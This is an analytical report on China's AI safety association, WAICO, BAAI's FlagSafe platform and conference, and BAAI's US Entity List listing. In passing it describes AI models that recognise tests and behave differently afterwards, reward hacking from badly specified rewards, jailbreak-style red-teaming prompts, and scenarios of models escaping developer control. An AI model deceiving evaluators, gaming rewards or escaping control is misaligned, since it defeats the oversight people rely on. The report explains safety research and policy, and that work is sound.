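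The November round was still due on the 17th, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel. The association could conceivably be given a role in it, but there is no evidence of that so far.

People close to the association may have had some influence as individuals. Just before the May summit, Xiao Qian, who holds senior posts at both of the Tsinghua policy centres that co-hosted the July meeting, called for narrow cooperation with the United States. Her suggestions included technical exchanges on safety evaluation and a way to communicate about AI incidents. The governments agreed to the second suggestion four months later, but other Chinese experts were proposing similar things, and nothing shows that her proposal led to the agreement.

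### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the Shanghai-based organisation that China had proposed a year earlier, was founded in July 2026. Unlike the association, it is made up of governments. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia among WAICO's 29 founding members. At WAIC the next day, Xi promised 5,000 AI training places over five years for people from developing countries.

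*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, describes WAICO as mainly a project to build infrastructure and skills in developing countries. WAICO can do things that the association cannot, such as admit states as members and organise aid between them. But no major Western democracy has joined, so it is poorly placed to talk to the British or American safety institute. Still, WAICO seems to have much more political support than the association, and Xi presented WAICO as a milestone in his speech.

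### Has the association achieved anything?

AI Frontiers wrote in October 2025 that the association had "so far taken little substantive action" on global-scale risks, and little has happened since to change that. Apart from meetings, the association's public record consists of a revision to pledges that CAICT had already launched and might well have updated anyway.

The same article also replies that the association provides an "authoritative formal channel" for discussing AI safety with China. With a recognised point of contact, foreign officials no longer have to guess whom to approach, as they did in 2024. Even if the association does little in ordinary times, it could be useful in an emergency, such as a dangerous model escaping its developer's control. This argument is reasonable, but the US–China talks weaken it, because the two governments agreed to create a new channel for AI incidents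 and announced no role for the association.

Paul Triolo, an analyst at Asia Society, thinks foreigners were wrong to look for a single Chinese safety institute, because China is building a network of specialised ones. Shanghai AI Laboratory develops the technical means of testing models, while groups in Beijing, including Tsinghua's, work on which risks to test for and on international standards. Triolo concedes that China has yet to combine these strengths into a trusted national evaluator. He also sees little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can demand access to other companies' models before release.

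Triolo's argument supports Chinese safety research better than it supports the association. The work he praises belongs to individual institutions, and one of them, Zeng Yi's Beijing institute, is not a member. His colleague Alvin Graylin was less impressed by the same conference, and reported that China's leading AI companies generally treat safety as compliance with rules rather than a research priority of their own.

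The 2025 plenary is probably the best example of the association making a contribution of its own. It put catastrophic misuse on the main programme of China's most important AI conference, with a planning agency official on stage. BAAI's contribution to that plenary and the later meetings is harder to find. Even Triolo, who counts many institutions as important, does not include BAAI among those he saw working together on safety at WAIC in 2026.

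## BAAI's own safety work since the launch, and the US trade restrictions on it

BAAI's most substantial safety work since the launch seems to be a platform for testing and defending large models. It has also devoted part of its annual conference to safety, and people from BAAI have contributed to reports led by others. Public accounts do not credit the association with any of this work, though some people and institutions are involved in both the work and the association.

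### A warning and a platform

In its technology outlook for 2026, BAAI warned that AI risks were shifting from obvious errors to subtler manipulation and deception. It wanted safety work to concentrate on interpretability (understanding how a model works internally) and "adaptive defence systems", according to TMTPOST's *China’s BAAI Sees AI Shifting From Language Models to Physical World Understanding*. The warning resembles the last of the 2024 red lines, on systems that mislead their designers or regulators. BAAI's leaders signed the red lines as individuals, but the outlook is the institute's own statement.

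But the warning was one of ten trends listed, and most of the others concerned robots, commercial products and "world models", which predict how physical surroundings will change. TMTPOST's summary gives no example of a deceptive model and no evidence for the shift.

A few months later BAAI did something more practical. In May 2026 it released FlagSafe, a safety platform for large models that brings together several research projects. Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026) describes three strands of work:

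- **Red-teaming.** Researchers attack a model, for instance with prompts designed to get around its safeguards, to find its weaknesses.
- **Blue-team defence.** Researchers develop protections against such attacks.
- **White-box analysis.** Researchers examine a model's internal workings to explain its behaviour, instead of judging it only by its answers.

White-box analysis is the part of this work most relevant to deception. A model that recognises a test could behave well during it and differently afterwards, and its answers alone might not reveal this. White-box analysis requires access to a model's internals, which BAAI has for its own models and for openly released models from other developers.

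FlagSafe looks like an advance on FlagEval, BAAI's older platform, which mostly measured capability. The size of the advance is hard to judge because Taibo's news flash is only a few lines long, with no test results or list of models. It is also unclear whether FlagSafe tests for loss of control, which FlagEval did not do in 2024.

Taibo names six FlagSafe partners, all Chinese universities or institutes. Only one, Peking University, is a member of the association. Two others belong to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but neither is the Institute of Automation, the academy's member. CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, the association's most experienced evaluators, are not among the six. They may still have contributed, since Taibo also mentions other institutions without naming them, but FlagSafe looks more like a separate research partnership than a project of the association.

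### Safety at the annual conference

In June 2025, BAAI held its first conference since the Paris launch. Beijing's mayor, Yin Yong, spoke at the opening and described AI as a key technology behind a new industrial transformation, according to Beijing Daily's *BAAI Conference 2025 Opens, Yin Yong Attends and Delivers Remarks* (2025). His attendance shows that the city still valued the conference ten weeks after the United States placed trade restrictions on BAAI.

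The conference of 12–13 June 2026 drew more than 10,000 people. Both keynote speakers at the opening had won the Turing Award, and both discussed how AI systems can go wrong. HyperAI Super Neural's *From Wudao to Wujie* (2026) summarises their talks. Whitfield Diffie, a pioneer of modern cryptography, spoke on security for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. He recommended formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that software meets its specification. He also wanted tighter limits on what agents can reach.

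Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, warned about badly specified rewards. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for certain results. If the reward does not match what the designers want, the system may learn to collect it in ways they did not intend. This is one of the oldest worries in AI safety, and it matters more as agents do longer tasks with less supervision.

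BAAI's chairman, Huang Tiejun, gave the starkest warning. He ended a speech at the forum on AI and neuroscience with a scale of AI development that he had first presented at the 2024 conference. Huanqiu's *2026智源大会闭幕,全景展现AI从数字世界迈向物理世界* (2026) reports the levels and the risk or change he attaches to each:

- **Level 0:** AI is below humans in cognition, and the main risk is that people misuse it. Huang considers this stage over.
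- **Level 1:** AI surpasses humans in cognition, which he believes is happening now. People can "lie flat", or stop making an effort, or they can develop "rational trust" in AI.
- **Level 2:** AI with a body surpasses humans too, in about 2035, and people can no longer physically control it.
- **Level 3:** Perception and cognition combine to produce consciousness, which he calls the "rise of the machines".
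- **Level 4:** AI becomes aware of itself, and humans may become an inferior species.
- **Level 5:** AI no longer depends on human knowledge or on the architecture of the brain, and may explore the universe alone.

Few heads of state-backed AI institutes talk like this in public. Yet Huanqiu reports no proposal from Huang for avoiding the later levels, and most of his speech was about BAAI's progress towards AI that understands and acts in the physical world. His institute is working on the abilities that he expects to put AI beyond physical control in about nine years. He may think that careful researchers should develop these abilities first, or that the change is coming whatever BAAI does, but Huanqiu's account doesn't make his reasons clear.

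A similar tension arose in a panel on advanced models that included BAAI's president, Wang Zhongyuan. The panel discussed recursive self-improvement, where AI systems help to build better AI systems. In a press release carried by Barchart (2026), BAAI reported the participants' view that "self-evolving AI may become a catalyst for future advances in AI". In 2024 Wang had signed a statement setting a red line against systems that improve themselves without explicit human approval and assistance. The two positions are compatible, because the red line allows self-improvement that people approve. But BAAI did not mention in the release any discussion of who would approve it or how.

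BAAI also released four AI agents at the conference. *AI进化加速 智能体迎来应用落地期* (Zheng, 2026) describes one that helps doctors read heart scans, one that serves as a personal assistant, and one called AREX that assists with scientific research from the literature search to the finished paper. The fourth, according to HyperAI Super Neural, looks for harmful proteins and combines computer simulation with laboratory tests. It could help biosecurity, for example by spotting dangerous toxins, but the same ability might help someone make them. The description is too short to show which use BAAI intends or whether it limits access.

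Safety was a minor theme of the event. The press release lists it alongside robots, education and computer hardware, and Huanqiu gives the two main themes as world models and agents. Neither account reports a joint safety statement like the one scientists signed in Beijing in 2024. They also don't mention the association, although BAAI's largest event of the year would have been a natural place to promote it.

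### Work with Singapore and the World Internet Conference

BAAI's best-documented practical cooperation with a foreign government on safety is with Singapore, though the documentation is thin. In half a sentence, Singer and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that Singapore had already collaborated with BAAI on red-teaming, so the work may well predate the association. They present it as a reason to think that the association could find foreign partners other than the United States, and do not suggest that the association was involved.

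A second link with Singapore is BAAI's founding chairman, Zhang Hongjiang. In April 2025 Singapore hosted a conference at which scientists discussed priorities for AI safety research. The resulting paper, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues, 2025), adopts a "defence-in-depth" model, in which several layers of safeguards protect against the failure of any one of them. Zhang co-authored the paper, as did Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Xu Wei, three of the association's leading figures.

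The conference shows that Chinese and Western safety researchers could still work together a month after the US listed BAAI. Its list of participants includes the head of safety systems at OpenAI, the lead of safe AI at Shanghai AI Laboratory, and an official from a member body of France's safety institute (SCAI, 2025). Zhang's contribution is weaker evidence about BAAI itself, because he no longer chairs BAAI and has long signed such documents in his own name.

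BAAI probably played a small part in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a late 2025 report by the World Internet Conference, a China-based international organisation. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on extreme risks, led the report, which calls for a global safety system centred on the United Nations. The writing group included nobody from BAAI. Bu Yuyan is the only person from BAAI in the report's long list of experts and contributors, which ranges from members of the programme to people who only commented on the text.

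People from six of the association's eight members worked on the report, if one counts Zeng's own Institute of Automation. The association itself is not among the contributing organisations. Its members seem to have joined the project separately, as they had joined international projects before 2025.

### How outsiders see BAAI's role

In June 2025, Singer and colleagues listed BAAI, CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory among the members of the association that had done substantial work on safety evaluations. They wrote that the evaluations tested for risks ranging from content harmful to China's image to help with making dangerous chemicals, and that the quality of the evaluations was sometimes unclear. They didn't specify which institution did which tests.

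Four months later, the same three researchers wrote in AI Frontiers that Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT evaluate AI systems for risks, but described BAAI as "a key convener" and a hub for technical AI development in Beijing. This later description fits the evidence better, although it may only be a shorter summary, since the article is largely based on the earlier paper and the researchers do not deny in it that BAAI evaluates models. They also describe BAAI as bringing people together over AI development in general, which is a broader role than convening on safety.

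Shanghai AI Laboratory had also moved ahead in the meantime. In July 2025, it and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier AI risks and an analysis of how Chinese and foreign models measured up against it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, noted that the work covered similar risks and used similar methods to those of British and American evaluators. FlagSafe might have improved the researchers' view of BAAI, but it came out seven months after their article. To match the Shanghai laboratory's work, BAAI would need to publish results for named models, including on severe risks.

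### The Entity List decision

On 25 March 2025, six weeks after the association's launch in Paris, the US Commerce Department added BAAI to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that cannot receive American goods and technology without a licence. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced 80 additions that day in *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025). It linked some of them to hypersonic weapons, Iranian drones and nuclear programmes, and 12 to advanced AI, supercomputers and AI chips.

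The Bureau of Industry and Security set out its formal grounds in *Additions to the Entity List* (2025). It accused BAAI and the company Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology of acquiring, or trying to acquire, American items to support China's military modernisation. It said the two "have developed large artificial intelligence (AI) models and advanced computing chips for defense purposes".

The bureau makes this accusation against both organisations together, so it is unclear whether it thinks BAAI developed models, chips or both. It probably means models, since BAAI is known for them. The rule lists both organisations on the same floor of the same Beijing building, but contains no explanation of how they are related.

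By law, the government needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a listed organisation threatens US security or foreign policy interests. The government does not have to publish those facts, and in this case it named no model, military customer or purchase. Outsiders therefore cannot check the accusation, which could rest on secret intelligence or on an ordinary research contract with a military university.

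BAAI responded the next day. *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (Cheng, 2025) reports that BAAI called the decision unjustified and urged the US to reverse it, arguing that its research was publicly accessible and that it had actively participated in international dialogues on AI safety. According to *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI cooperation* (Chen), BAAI was "shocked" and called the listing a "mistake", saying it was a non-governmental, non-profit institution.

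These arguments do not quite answer the accusation, because an institute can publish its models and also adapt some of them for an army. The term "non-governmental" also means little for an institute that depends largely on public money. Neither Cheng nor Chen quotes BAAI as specifically denying that it had done defence work, although the word "mistake" may imply a denial. The US has offered nothing in public that BAAI could rebut.

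As the two journalists report it, BAAI's appeal to its safety record referred only to dialogues and not to the association. Perhaps BAAI did not want to involve its partners in the dispute, or did not think the association would impress American officials.

### What the listing forbids

Anyone sending BAAI an item covered by US export rules needs a licence, and the government starts from a presumption of refusal. This is slightly milder than the "policy of denial" it applied to the ten other organisations in the same rule, mostly makers of servers and supercomputers, because BAAI could in theory persuade the government to approve a particular transaction.

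The restriction also applies to organisations outside the US. A laboratory in Singapore or London, for example, would need a licence to re-export a controlled American product to BAAI. The restriction also covers certain products made outside the US, broadly those that depend on American technology. Because BAAI trains large models, its most obvious loss is access to advanced chips.

According to AI Frontiers, non-commercial contact with BAAI remains legal under the listing, but the exact limits are unclear on a subject as technical as AI. Inviting BAAI's researchers to a public conference should be safe, but giving them unpublished software for testing whether a model can help make a weapon might count as a transfer of technology.

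This uncertainty most affects joint testing, the kind of cooperation that safety institutes exist to do. Each side has to share tools, methods and sometimes dangerous questions, which a dialogue about principles doesn't require. A cautious foreign institute could reasonably choose to test models with the Shanghai laboratory instead, because working with BAAI would require legal advice. It might also worry about its reputation, since the US has accused BAAI of working for China's military. AI Frontiers predicted a "chilling effect" for such reasons, and Singer and colleagues thought the listing could make it harder to deal with the association's members.

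The rule that listed BAAI does not list the association, so an American official can still approach it through Tsinghua. The coalition's loose structure helps here, because restrictions on one member need not stop the others. But a foreign government that wants to work with the whole association has to consider BAAI's listing.

### Effects since 2025

Neither Singer and colleagues nor AI Frontiers names a joint safety project that the listing ended. Both were writing within seven months of the listing, and a chilling effect is also hard to observe because it mostly consists of projects that nobody proposes.

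The more visible parts of BAAI's international work have continued. Huanqiu reports that the June 2026 conference brought together people from more than 20 leading foreign institutions, including Meta, Nvidia, Harvard and MIT. Meta and Nvidia are American technology companies whose lawyers must know about the listing. Diffie and Barto are also American, and Diffie attended in person. BAAI reported more than 600 million global downloads of its models in March 2025 and more than a billion in June 2026. This suggests that the listing has not led scientists to shun BAAI, but giving a talk or downloading a model carries much less legal risk than testing models together.

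BAAI appears to want to rely less on American hardware. By June 2026 its FlagOS software allowed AI models to run on 32 kinds of chip from 18 suppliers, according to HyperAI Super Neural. In its outlook for 2026, BAAI had recommended such software to reduce supply-chain risks. Many Chinese organisations have the same aim, including some the US has not listed, so the listing may have strengthened BAAI's interest without causing it.

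BAAI will find it hard to get off the list. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, can add an organisation by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one, so the Defense Department alone could keep BAAI on it. BAAI was therefore probably still listed in late 2026.
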